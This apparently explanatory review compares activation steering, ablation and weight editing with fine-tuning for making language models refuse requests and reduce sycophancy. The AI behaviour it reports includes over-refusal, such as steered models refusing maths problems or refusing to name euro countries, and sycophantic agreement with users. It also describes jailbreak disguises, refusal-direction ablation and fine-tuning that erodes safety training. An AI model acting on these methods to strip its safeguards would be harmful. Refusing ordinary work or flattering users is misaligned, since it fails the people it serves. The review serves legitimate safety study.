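# Safety interventions without gradient training compared with fine-tuning: generalization, durability and side effects

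## How a model can be changed without training it

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its responses depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. People often want to change a finished model in ways such as shortening its answers, making it decline dangerous requests, or stopping it from reproducing memorized text. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. In another family of methods, a researcher inspects the numbers inside the model, computes a change from them and applies it directly, without further training.

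A fine-tuned model and one changed directly, without gradient training, can look alike in a quick test, but they may differ on unfamiliar prompts, after further training, or in behavior that nobody meant to change. Few studies have compared the two approaches. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Weights to Activations* that research on activation steering, one of the direct methods, mostly compares steering methods with each other or with prompting.

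### Activations, weights and gradient descent

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the values in the residual stream and inside the layers when the model processes a given text. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay the same until someone edits or trains the model.

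Most of the weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix W multiplies an input vector z to produce an output vector Wz, and each entry of Wz is a weighted sum of the entries of z. Some layers also add a fixed vector b, the bias, which is the same for every input. Between these multiplications, the model applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

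Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example, for instance by how little probability it gives to the correct next token. The gradient shows, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples, often thousands of times.

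Fine-tuning runs this procedure on a finished model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with the desired answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrices unchanged. It trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

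A developer who wants briefer answers might use SFT, collecting a few hundred prompts with short answers and training the model on them. Gradient descent changes whatever weights make the example answers more probable, without separating brevity from their other features. If the short answers also happen to be informal, the model may become more informal too.

### Adding a direction and removing one

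Activation steering relies on the idea that models represent many concepts, at least roughly, as directions in the space of activations. If there is a direction for brevity, moving an activation along it should shorten the answer. To find one, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, wrote each of a set of requests in two versions, one plain and one with an extra sentence such as "The answer should be brief." They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and took the difference of the averages:

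v = (mean activation with the brevity instruction) − (mean activation without it)

Both versions share a topic, so the topic mostly cancels out. Dividing v by its own length gives a direction d of length 1. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of d to the activation h, at one layer and at every token:

h′ = h + a·d

The number a sets the strength of the steering. In one example, the prompt asked for a movie plot and gave no instruction about length. The answer was 324 words long without steering, 81 words at a strength of 20, and 23 words at 40. Computing v required only running the model normally and taking an average.

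Directional ablation takes out whatever an activation contains along d. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this formula:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

Here d·h is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of d and h and adding the results. Because d has length 1, d·h is how far h extends in the direction of d. Subtracting (d·h)d from h leaves a vector with no component along d. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position so that the direction could not reappear in later layers.

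Ablation can also go into the weights, so that nobody has to intervene while the model runs. Suppose a matrix W writes its output Wz to the residual stream. Ablating d from that output gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d dᵀW)z

where dᵀ is d written as a row. The bracket on the right does not depend on z, so a researcher can compute it once and store it in place of W. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and for any biases there, has the same effect as ablating at run time. The subtracted part, d dᵀW, is the product of one column and one row. That makes it a rank-one matrix, and it alters the output of W along d only.

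Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, scaled this edit by a factor a, which let them remove a direction partly. Changing the edit's minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction instead. Amplifying a brevity direction in five models cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on prompts that already asked for a very brief summary. That request matters because amplification can only multiply a feature that is already present.

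Adding a constant vector cannot be built into W in this way, because a matrix always gives zero for a zero input. Glass and colleagues therefore treat it as something that happens only at run time. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change to the bias b. Both descriptions are right, but the bias can store the vector only if the layer has a bias term, and many current models leave it out.

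### A worked example

In a toy model, each activation is a pair of numbers. The first measures how strongly the activation represents a request for brevity and the second represents the topic, so the brevity direction is d = (1, 0). A prompt that asks for a short answer gives the activation (3, 4), and the same prompt without that request gives (0, 4).

Suppose the direction d is (1, 0). Adding 2d moves every activation h by the same amount, so (3, 4) becomes (5, 4) and (0, 4) becomes (2, 4). Ablating d subtracts (d·h)d, so the change depends on h. It turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), because d·h is 3, and leaves (0, 4) unchanged, because d·h is 0.

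Training a matrix gives a different pattern, in which the change depends on the activation. Suppose the only training example is that (3, 4) should become (5, 4), and gradient descent on the squared error starts with an update of zero. Each step is then a multiple of the error times the example input, and the final update adds (2/25)(3h₁ + 4h₂) to the first entry of an activation (h₁, h₂). It adds 2 for (3, 4), as intended, and 1.28 for (0, 4). It adds nothing for (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the training example.

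| Activation | Add 2d | Ablate d | Learned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (1.28, 4) |
| (4, −3) | (6, −3) | (0, −3) | (4, −3) |

On the training example, the constant push and the learned update give the same result. When the activation is (4, −3), the push has the same effect as before, but the learned update does nothing. A constant push affects every prompt, including those where it isn't wanted. Ablation changes each activation in proportion to how much of the targeted direction it contains. A learned update affects new prompts to the extent that their activations resemble those from training. These differences are a reason to expect the methods to generalize differently, but they don't prove it, because with enough varied examples a learned update may behave much like a constant push.

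Real models are also less regular than the toy model. Later layers process a shifted activation together with everything else in the prompt, so the same shift can affect the text differently from one prompt to another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Vectors worked better when the activation differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions.

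Ablation assumes that zero is a harmless value. If ordinary prompts in the toy model had a first number of 1, ablation would change it to 0, a value it might rarely take otherwise. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that the model Hermes Eagle produced nonsense after ablation.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares changing the weights with steering for the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For small changes, the two formulas are nearly the same, but changing the weights adds a term from the MLP's last matrix. Steering can imitate this term if applied after the MLP, but not before it.

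A difference remains because the layer adds the MLP's output F(x) back to its input x. Retraining the last matrix reweights F(x) alone, while steering after the addition acts on x + F(x) as a whole. If F is ReLU, an input of 1 gives a sum of 2 and an input of −1 gives −1. Retraining can change the first result without the second, but multiplying the sum by a number changes both. (Steering in this analysis may multiply an activation as well as shift it.)

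### Changing the weights directly

Pruning sets selected weights, or whole neurons, to zero. Engineers normally use it to make models smaller, so they remove the weights that matter least. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) contrasts this with weight editing, which changes the weights that matter most. Pruning against a behavior is closer to editing, since it removes weights that matter a great deal for something unwanted. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out such a procedure. For long-winded answers it would go as follows:

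1. Collect a pruning set of long-winded answers and a preservation set of answers that should stay as they are.
2. Score each weight by the predicted rise in the loss on the long-winded answers if that weight were zero. A high score means that removing the weight should make those answers less likely.
3. Protect the weights that score high on the preservation set.
4. Set the highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, all at once, and measure what the model now does.

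The final measurement is necessary because the scores are only predictions. The amount of pruning also matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) removed neurons from mathematics and coding models and found that errors and failed outputs rose sharply when they removed more than 15–20% of them.

A rank-one edit adds the product of one column and one row to a matrix. Embedded ablation makes such an edit to many matrices at once. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), edits a single matrix this way to change a single fact. It treats the matrix as a lookup table and changes the output for one entry. The edit works in one direction only, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits.

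Other direct edits come from studying what particular weights do. *Scalpel and Brush* describes earlier work in which a leading language model examined the weights of a small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and found why the small model got stuck in loops while reasoning. The leading model then changed 131,072 of those weights, about 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

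Weight arithmetic adds and subtracts whole sets of weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding a multiple of τ to the original weights θ gives a new model, θ + λτ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

### Where training comes back in

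Weight arithmetic involves no gradient descent itself, but someone must first train a model to produce the weight difference it uses. Weight steering, the version that *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses as a baseline, first requires two LoRA fine-tuning runs.

Steering vectors can come from training too. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with LoRA, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and used the average difference in activations to steer the original without changing its weights. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) optimizes the vector itself, with an objective modeled on DPO, because vectors from activation differences may not match the desired behavior well. ROME also includes a training step. It uses gradient descent to find the output that makes the model state the new fact, as *Locating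 and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that even the plain average of the activation differences minimizes a loss, the average squared distance to those differences. Computing the average solves this problem exactly, without repeated gradient steps. The more important difference from SFT is that this loss measures distance between activations, while SFT's loss measures the probability of the desired answer.

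Vectors trained by gradient descent can work better or worse than vectors computed without it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers without spoiling them. On a scale from 0 to 2, vectors from a difference of means averaged 0.239 and LoRA averaged 0.615. One kind of gradient-trained vector, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, but another, trained only to maximize the probability of the example answers, scored 0.026, the lowest of all. Adila and colleagues had much better results with trained changes to activations, which on average came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

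A training-free intervention can be defined as a change that someone computes directly, without training the model's weights on examples of the behavior. Vectors from gradient descent or from fine-tuned models are borderline cases, so results with them are weak evidence about what happens without training.

### Generalization, durability and side effects

Out-of-distribution generalization is the extent to which a change holds for inputs unlike the examples used to make it. For instance, a steering vector for brevity derived from general-knowledge questions might fail to shorten emails. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found that vectors for writing preferences can lose some of their effect when researchers derive them from style examples and apply them to summaries and emails.

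Durability is how much of the effect remains after further training. For brevity, Glass and colleagues measure it as

preservation = (L_base − L_after) / (L_base − L_steered)

where L is the average answer length in the original model, after further training, and right after steering. If steering cut answers from 108 to 61 tokens and later training brought them back up to 80, preservation would be 28/47, or about 0.6. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived and 0 that none did.

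This measure suits changes that are in the weights. A vector added at run time can be switched off, or recomputed after further training. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility as a strength of steering, but it is a drawback for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave the vector out. Further training can also undo damage. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam recovered much of the performance of their pruned models by fine-tuning them.

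Side effects are all the other changes that come with the intended one, and specificity is the degree to which a method avoids them. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. A briefer model should still solve the same mathematics problems.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior stays intact. The briefer model should still write a long essay for a user who asks for one.
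- Robust specificity means that this related behavior also survives unusual or adversarial prompts.

Robust specificity concerns whether everything that should stay the same does so on unfamiliar inputs. It is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution generalization, which concerns whether the intended change carries over to those inputs.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should start from the same data. Otherwise a difference in how far they generalize may only reflect a difference in the examples. Wu and colleagues gave their methods a common set of 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, but the fine-tuning runs used only the half with the concept.

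The methods should also be compared at settings that change the target behavior by the same amount. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct fine-tuning of one matrix. In each case, as strength increased, the model's preference for the target concept rose and then leveled off, while its ability to write coherent, relevant text was best near zero strength and declined from there. Whichever method is applied more weakly will therefore tend to appear to have fewer side effects. If the target behavior is brevity, a researcher could adjust both methods until answers average 60 tokens before comparing the damage. A LoRA fine-tune can be adjusted by multiplying its update by a number before adding it to the model's weights. *C-ΔΘ* similarly matches methods on refusals of harmful requests before comparing their refusals of harmless ones.

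Comparing methods at equal strength also separates the side effects of the method from those of the behavior it produces. A short answer leaves things out, whatever method made the model write it. When Stolfo and colleagues steered models toward particular output formats, answer quality fell about as much as when they put the same instruction in the prompt.

Finally, a fair comparison requires proper tuning on both sides. Results from a steering vector at a badly chosen layer are weak evidence of how well steering works, and the same is true of fine-tuning with a poor learning rate. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the best on half of the test instructions and reported scores on the other half. *Scalpel and Brush* adds two easy checks, a random edit of the same shape and a plain instruction in the prompt.

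Studies often meet only some of these conditions. Glass and colleagues, for example, measured how well brevity from embedded steering lasts, but they note that they did not test models that had learned brevity through training. Their results therefore don't show whether brevity from fine-tuning would have lasted longer.

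## Teaching a model to decline requests by steering, supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Two groups of researchers have taught the same models to decline requests by both steering and fine-tuning, a comparison that is missing for brevity. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, made models decline questions about harmless topics such as rivers. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, worked with harmful requests and also measured how much of the effect remained after further training. Steering did well in the earlier study and mostly badly in the later one, largely because the researchers set up the steering differently.

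### Declining questions about rivers

Most chat models have already been through safety training, so a test with dangerous topics would mix the effects of that training with those of the new intervention. Vasisht and colleagues avoided this by using 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. In the graph, the Nile is an instance of a river, and rivers and oceans are both bodies of water. A model taught to decline questions about rivers should therefore also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans and about bodies of water in general.

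The generalization score is the share of questions about concepts below the target, such as the Nile, that the model declines. The specificity score is the share of questions about concepts above and beside the target that it still answers. A model that declines every question gets 100% for generalization and 0% for specificity, and a model that declines none gets the reverse.

GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each concept, 20 for building the interventions and 30 for testing them. To recognize refusals, a program searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot"; it agreed with human labels on 93.8% of a sample. The researchers compared five methods:

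- a plain instruction in the prompt to decline questions about the concept
- the same instruction with six worked examples and a request to reason first
- activation steering
- SFT on 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers
- the same SFT followed by DPO on 960 pairs of answers, in which the refusal was the better answer for the target concept and those below it, and the ordinary answer was better elsewhere

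The steering was conditional, a type that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced because a refusal vector on its own affects every prompt. With such a vector, one of their models would not even name two countries that use the euro. Conditional steering therefore uses two vectors. A condition vector c represents the topic, and a refusal vector v pushes the model toward declining:

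h′ = h + s·a·v

The switch s is 1 if the activation h is similar enough to c, and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 0.5, a question about rivers whose activation has a similarity of 0.8 turns the switch on. A question about the Nile with a similarity of 0.4 leaves it off, so the model answers as usual however large a is.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that, when the goal was to reduce toxic text, the switch that turns steering on often stayed off when it was needed, so steering more strongly helped little. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which a switch meant for harmful prompts turned on for mathematics problems. The models refused to solve them and scored 0% on two mathematics tests.

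### Broad refusals or precise ones

The table gives average percentages from Vasisht and colleagues. The prompting rows cover six models and the others cover four, because steering and fine-tuning required access to the weights.

| Method | Target concept declined | Generalization | Specificity | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74 | 51 | 85 | 47 |
| Instruction with examples | 94 | 73 | 75 | 32 |
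| Conditional steering | 87 | 61 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT | 87 | 79 | 69 | 10 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63 | 46 | 85 | 39 |

The gap is the absolute difference between generalization and specificity, calculated for each model and then averaged. This is why the instruction with examples has a gap of 32 although its average generalization and specificity are nearly equal. It led to far too many refusals on Gemma 2 2B and too few on Mistral 7B.

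Vasisht and colleagues conclude that SFT offers the best trade-off because it has the smallest gap between the two scores, and they interpret the wider gaps of prompting and steering as a sign of over-refusal. But steering's gap was wide because steered models declined too few questions about concepts below the target. They answered 86% of the questions they were supposed to answer, compared with 69% after SFT. A small gap is also a poor measure of quality, since a method that scored 20% on both would have a gap of zero. The two scores add up to 147 for steering and 149 for SFT, so the two methods are practically tied.

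The same problem affects what looks like a reversal later in the study. Vasisht and colleagues repeated the test with 156 combined concepts, such as dumping plastics in rivers. Now steering had the smallest gap, 10 points, and SFT had the largest, 43. But the scores behind these gaps had moved almost in parallel:

| Method | Generalization, single → combined | Specificity, single → combined |
|---|---|---|
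| Conditional steering | 61 → 73 | 86 → 64 |
| SFT | 79 → 90 | 69 → 48 |

Both methods produced more refusals of every kind. This brought the two scores closer together for steering, which had led to too few refusals, but pushed them further apart for SFT, which had already led to many. The sums of the two scores were again close, at 136.5 and 138. In both tests, SFT gave broader refusals and steering more precise ones, and neither was clearly better overall. A lower threshold for the switch might have made steering's refusals broader, but the study used only one threshold per concept and layer.

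The training data may also explain part of SFT's breadth. SFT trained the model to refuse 20 questions about the target concept and 20 about concepts below it, so it directly trained the behavior that the generalization score measures. The condition vector came from 20 related questions, only five of which were about lower concepts. In Llama 3.1, after prompting or steering, refusals were 20–60% less common for concepts five steps below the target than for concepts one step below. After fine-tuning, they were as common or more common at five steps, as one would expect if the examples had taught the model about the lower concepts directly.

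The models' mistakes about the concept graph are a weaker explanation for their failures to generalize. Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each lower concept belonged to the one above it, and wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the failures.

None of the methods worked well against disguised requests. The researchers tested 30 concepts in Llama 3.1 with ten known kinds of disguise and counted the worst result. The refusal rate fell from 95% to 0.3% for steering, from 80% to 0.3% for SFT, and from 72% to 0% for SFT with DPO. The instruction with examples did best, with a refusal rate of 67%.

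### The same trade-off among steering methods

How much specificity a refusal costs depends heavily on the kind of steering. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected harmful requests that models had actually answered, 50 for each model. They surrounded each one with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbors. Five of the neighbors copied the structure of the request, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, in percent:

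| Steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Same push for every prompt | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Conditional (on or off) | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to a signal of how harmful the prompt is, and AlphaSteer learns an adjustment meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. Constant-strength steering and AdaSteer blocked almost the same share of harmful requests, but with constant-strength steering the model answered fewer than a third of similar harmless ones. Steering methods can therefore differ by 58 points in specificity while generalizing about equally well. Comparing one steering method with one kind of fine-tuning is weak evidence about the two families as a whole.

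MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can miss this kind of damage. Conditional steering lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbors that the model answered fell by 26 points. Canesse and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether a model fine-tuned on the same failures would have answered more of the neighbors.

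### Declining harmful requests

Guan and colleagues used the same 5,406 prompts for all their methods, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. They applied the methods to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran DPO with LoRA, using the safe answer in each pair as the preferred one. For the three steering methods, they took activations from the answers.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA). Like the brevity vector, the CAA vector is a difference between average activations, here on prompts with safe answers and on the same prompts with unsafe answers. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the two texts in a pair differed only in the final letter. Guan and colleagues used whole answers and recorded the activation at the last token, so their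 pairs also differed in wording, length and much else.

Probe-based steering follows *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). A probe is a small classifier that takes activations, h, as input. Here it estimates the probability that an answer is safe as sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The estimate rises fastest when h moves in the direction of w, so w can serve as a steering direction. Li and colleagues used probes to make models more truthful, shifting activations only in the attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) whose probes were most accurate. Guan and colleagues instead added one direction at a single layer.

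Flow-based steering, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network u. The network computes a direction from the current activation, the activation moves a short way along it, and the network computes a new direction from there:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·u(hₖ, tₖ)

N is the number of steps, three in both studies. T sets the total strength, and tₖ = kT/N is how far along the process is at step k. If u always produced the same vector, the steps would add up to T·u, which is ordinary steering. Because u depends on the activation, the path can bend, and different tokens can move in different directions. When Jin and colleagues used one step instead of three, their average score for adding a new concept to a model's answers fell from 1.015 to 0.837, on a scale from 0 to 2. Guan and colleagues trained their network to move activations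 from unsafe answers toward those from safe ones.

Only CAA is strictly training-free. Gradient descent fits the probe to labeled activations and trains the flow network, which took ten passes through the data in this study. Neither the probe nor the flow network changes the model's own weights.

Guan and colleagues then tested the models on about 310 harmful requests under two disguises. One set up a role-play, and the other told the model not to refuse. An automated judge, which agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of a sample, decided whether each answer gave usable help. For over-refusal, they used harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Afterward they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with no connection to safety and ran the tests again. They did not repeat DPO or compute new steering vectors. These are the averages over the three models, as shares from 0 to 1, before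 and after the harmless fine-tuning:

| Method | Attack success, role-play | Attack success, told not to refuse | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.288 → 0.394 | 0.205 → 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.017 → 0.149 | 0.277 → 0.175 |
| CAA | 0.407 → 0.739 | 0.291 → 0.398 | 0.217 → 0.164 |
| Probe-based | 0.409 → 0.735 | 0.289 → 0.391 | 0.203 → 0.164 |
| Flow-based | 0.308 → 0.602 | 0.198 → 0.358 | 0.281 → 0.308 |

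### Why two steering methods did almost nothing

CAA and probe-based steering left the models about as vulnerable as before. But fixed vectors can produce refusals. Vasisht and colleagues got them in 87% of cases, and Canesse and colleagues got them in about 87–96% when they steered every prompt the same way.

Steering strength is one likely reason for the difference. Guan and colleagues added vectors of length 1 at a strength of 1, while the brevity experiments used a direction of the same length at strengths of 20 and 40. These numbers are not strictly comparable because activations differ in size between models, but a strength of 1 may have been too small to matter.

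The direction may have been wrong as well. When Guan and colleagues later raised the strength to 4, CAA increased attack success from 0.388 to 0.618 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, although the vector pointed from unsafe answers to safe ones. An activation from the last token of an answer may reflect how safe answers end more than the decision to decline, which usually comes at the start. Vasisht and colleagues built their refusal vector with openings such as "I'm sorry, I cannot," then adjusted the layers and the strength until the model declined more than 90% of a set of test questions.

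Where a model is steered also matters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared steering in the residual stream with steering a block's output just before it enters the stream. Only the second approach reduced attack success to a low level. With conditional steering in the residual stream, attack success was 100%, but this figure exaggerates the danger because the steering had reduced the answers to repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance.

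The results for CAA and the probe are therefore weak evidence about what well-tuned fixed vectors can do. The useful comparison in this study is between DPO and flow-based steering, both of which involve gradient descent.

### Is steering more durable?

After further training, the role-play attack succeeded less often against DPO than against flow-based steering (0.436 compared with 0.602). The success rate had risen more for DPO (by 0.409 compared with 0.294), but from a much lower starting point, so the smaller increase for steering isn't enough to show that it survives further training better. The results for CAA and the probe can't settle which approach is more durable, because both had almost no effect before the further training.

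Harmless fine-tuning also made the untreated models, which had never had the safety intervention, much easier to attack. Their increase of 0.324 matches most of DPO's increase. A fairer measure compares each treated model with an untreated one at the same stage. DPO's advantage over the untreated models fell from 0.384 to 0.299 on the role-play attack, so it kept 78% of that advantage, and it kept 90% under the instruction not to refuse. The advantage of flow-based steering grew by 29% on the role-play attack but fell by 60% under the instruction not to refuse.

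The growth comes from a single model, as the role-play results show:

| Model | Untreated | DPO | Flow-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.833 → 0.849 | 0.013 → 0.410 | 0.652 → 0.780 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 → 0.393 | 0.000 → 0.029 | 0.153 → 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.233 → 0.962 | 0.067 → 0.869 | 0.118 → 0.927 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, flow-based steering had almost no effect at first but a large effect afterward. In the two Qwen models, it kept 38% and 30% of its advantage, while DPO kept 54% and 56%. DPO had the lower final rate in all six combinations of model and attack. Flow-based steering ended slightly ahead only for undisguised requests in the two larger models, where all the rates were below 2%.

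Even the Llama result depended on the layer. When Guan and colleagues retrained the flow network for layer 8 instead of layer 16, the success rate of role-play attacks was lower at first, at 0.077, but rose to 0.712 after the harmless fine-tuning. A setting that looks better before further training can be worse afterward, so testing a single setting gives little evidence of how durable the method is.

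None of this shows that DPO is safe to leave alone. After harmless fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B gave usable help with 87% of the role-play requests despite its earlier DPO training. Nor does it show how steering would do with an updated vector, since the researchers deliberately kept the old one. (Steering written into the weights faces a different test, because further training can alter the edit itself.)

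Guan and colleagues also tried a repair that requires no new safety training of the model. They ran each finished answer through a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, used a probe on the larger model's activations to flag unsafe answers, and replaced every flagged answer with a standard refusal. For the 14B model with DPO and harmless fine-tuning, average attack success over the two disguises fell from 0.500 to 0.042, while over-refusal rose only from 0.108 to 0.124. Monitors based on the text instead of the activations also worked.

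### Over-refusal and general ability

DPO and flow-based steering both raised the average over-refusal rate from about 21% to 28%, mostly because of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It refused 48% of the harmless prompts before either intervention, 69% with DPO and 63% with flow-based steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO slightly lowered over-refusal from 10.8% to 8.8%, while flow-based steering raised it to 14.8%.

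Fine-tuning on harmless data removed most of the extra refusals that DPO had caused, but also part of DPO's protection. With flow-based steering, however, the same fine-tuning raised average over-refusal to 0.308 and led the models to refuse fewer harmful requests.

The loss of general ability was also concentrated in the smallest model. Average MMLU accuracy was 0.659 without treatment, 0.653 with DPO and 0.616 with flow-based steering. Flow-based steering lowered accuracy from 0.576 to 0.432 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but raised it slightly in the two larger models.

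After harmless fine-tuning, the average MMLU scores were 0.666 for DPO and 0.600 for flow-based steering. The steering figures need some caution because the steered Qwen2.5-1.5B had exactly the same scores before and after fine-tuning on MMLU, a mathematics test and a programming test. This is odd, since the same fine-tuning cut the untreated model's mathematics score from 0.615 to 0.410.

### How much data, and from which domain

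Flow-based steering had an advantage with few examples. Guan and colleagues varied the number of training pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured attack success when the prompt told the model not to refuse. The untreated model's attack success rate was 0.349.

| Filtered pairs | DPO | Flow-based | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.318 | 0.345 |
| 200 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.340 |
| 500 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.343 |
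| 1,000 | 0.240 | 0.263 | 0.346 |
| 2,000 | 0.128 | 0.269 | 0.343 |
| 5,406 | 0.003 | 0.256 | 0.349 |

With 200 pairs, flow-based steering achieved most of its eventual gain, while DPO had improved little. DPO overtook it somewhere between 500 and 1,000 pairs. Part of DPO's later gain may come from longer training, because every run made the same number of passes through the data, so larger sets meant more gradient steps. CAA did not improve with more pairs. More examples make its average direction more precise, but that doesn't help if the direction itself is unhelpful.

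These pairs had been filtered so that one answer was clearly safe and the other clearly unsafe. The original dataset also labels each answer as safe or unsafe, but both answers in a pair can have the same label. DPO needed all 63,094 original pairs to reach 0.099, which is worse than its result with 5,406 filtered pairs. Flow-based steering showed no steady improvement on the original data.

The scaling results may also help explain why DPO did so poorly for Vasisht and colleagues. They used only 960 pairs, and in the later study DPO was still far from its best with that many. Two thirds of their pairs also favored answering over declining.

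Guan and colleagues trained each method on one domain of harm (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity) or on a general mixture, and tested it on all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on the general mixture lowered attack success for cybercrime from 0.612 to 0.249, and flow-based steering lowered it to 0.483. Training on a single domain also transferred to general harmful requests. DPO on physical harm alone cut their attack success rate from 0.373 to 0.080, compared with 0.338 for flow-based steering. It also reduced cybercrime attacks more than DPO on cybercrime did (0.249 against 0.423), although the cybercrime set was only about half as large.

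DPO did not always do best. In Qwen2.5-14B, with 1,500 general pairs, flow-based steering lowered the rate for general requests from 0.387 to 0.299, while DPO lowered it to 0.323. Training on cybercrime with either method made this model slightly more vulnerable to general requests. CAA and probe-based steering left rates close to those of the untreated models in nearly every combination, as in the main test.

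## Changing sycophancy by steering, weight arithmetic or fine-tuning

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Panickssery and colleagues give an example in which a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When they added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B Chat, the model called this "a great idea." When they subtracted the vector, it explained that such a diet would be unhealthy.

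Success in reducing sycophancy is harder to judge than success in refusing harmful requests, because agreeing with the user is often correct. Making a model contradict everybody would remove the sycophancy without making the model more truthful, a risk that *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls over-correction. A good intervention changes the model's answer when the user is wrong and preserves it when the user is right, including on subjects not covered by the examples used to develop it.

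### An early claim for steering

Panickssery and colleagues used the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions about sycophancy for CAA, their steering method, and for SFT. Each question had one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer. They computed a steering vector from these questions and also trained two copies of Llama 2 7B Chat, one to pick the sycophantic answers and one to pick the others. They then tested the models on 50 new multiple-choice questions and on 50 open-ended questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10.

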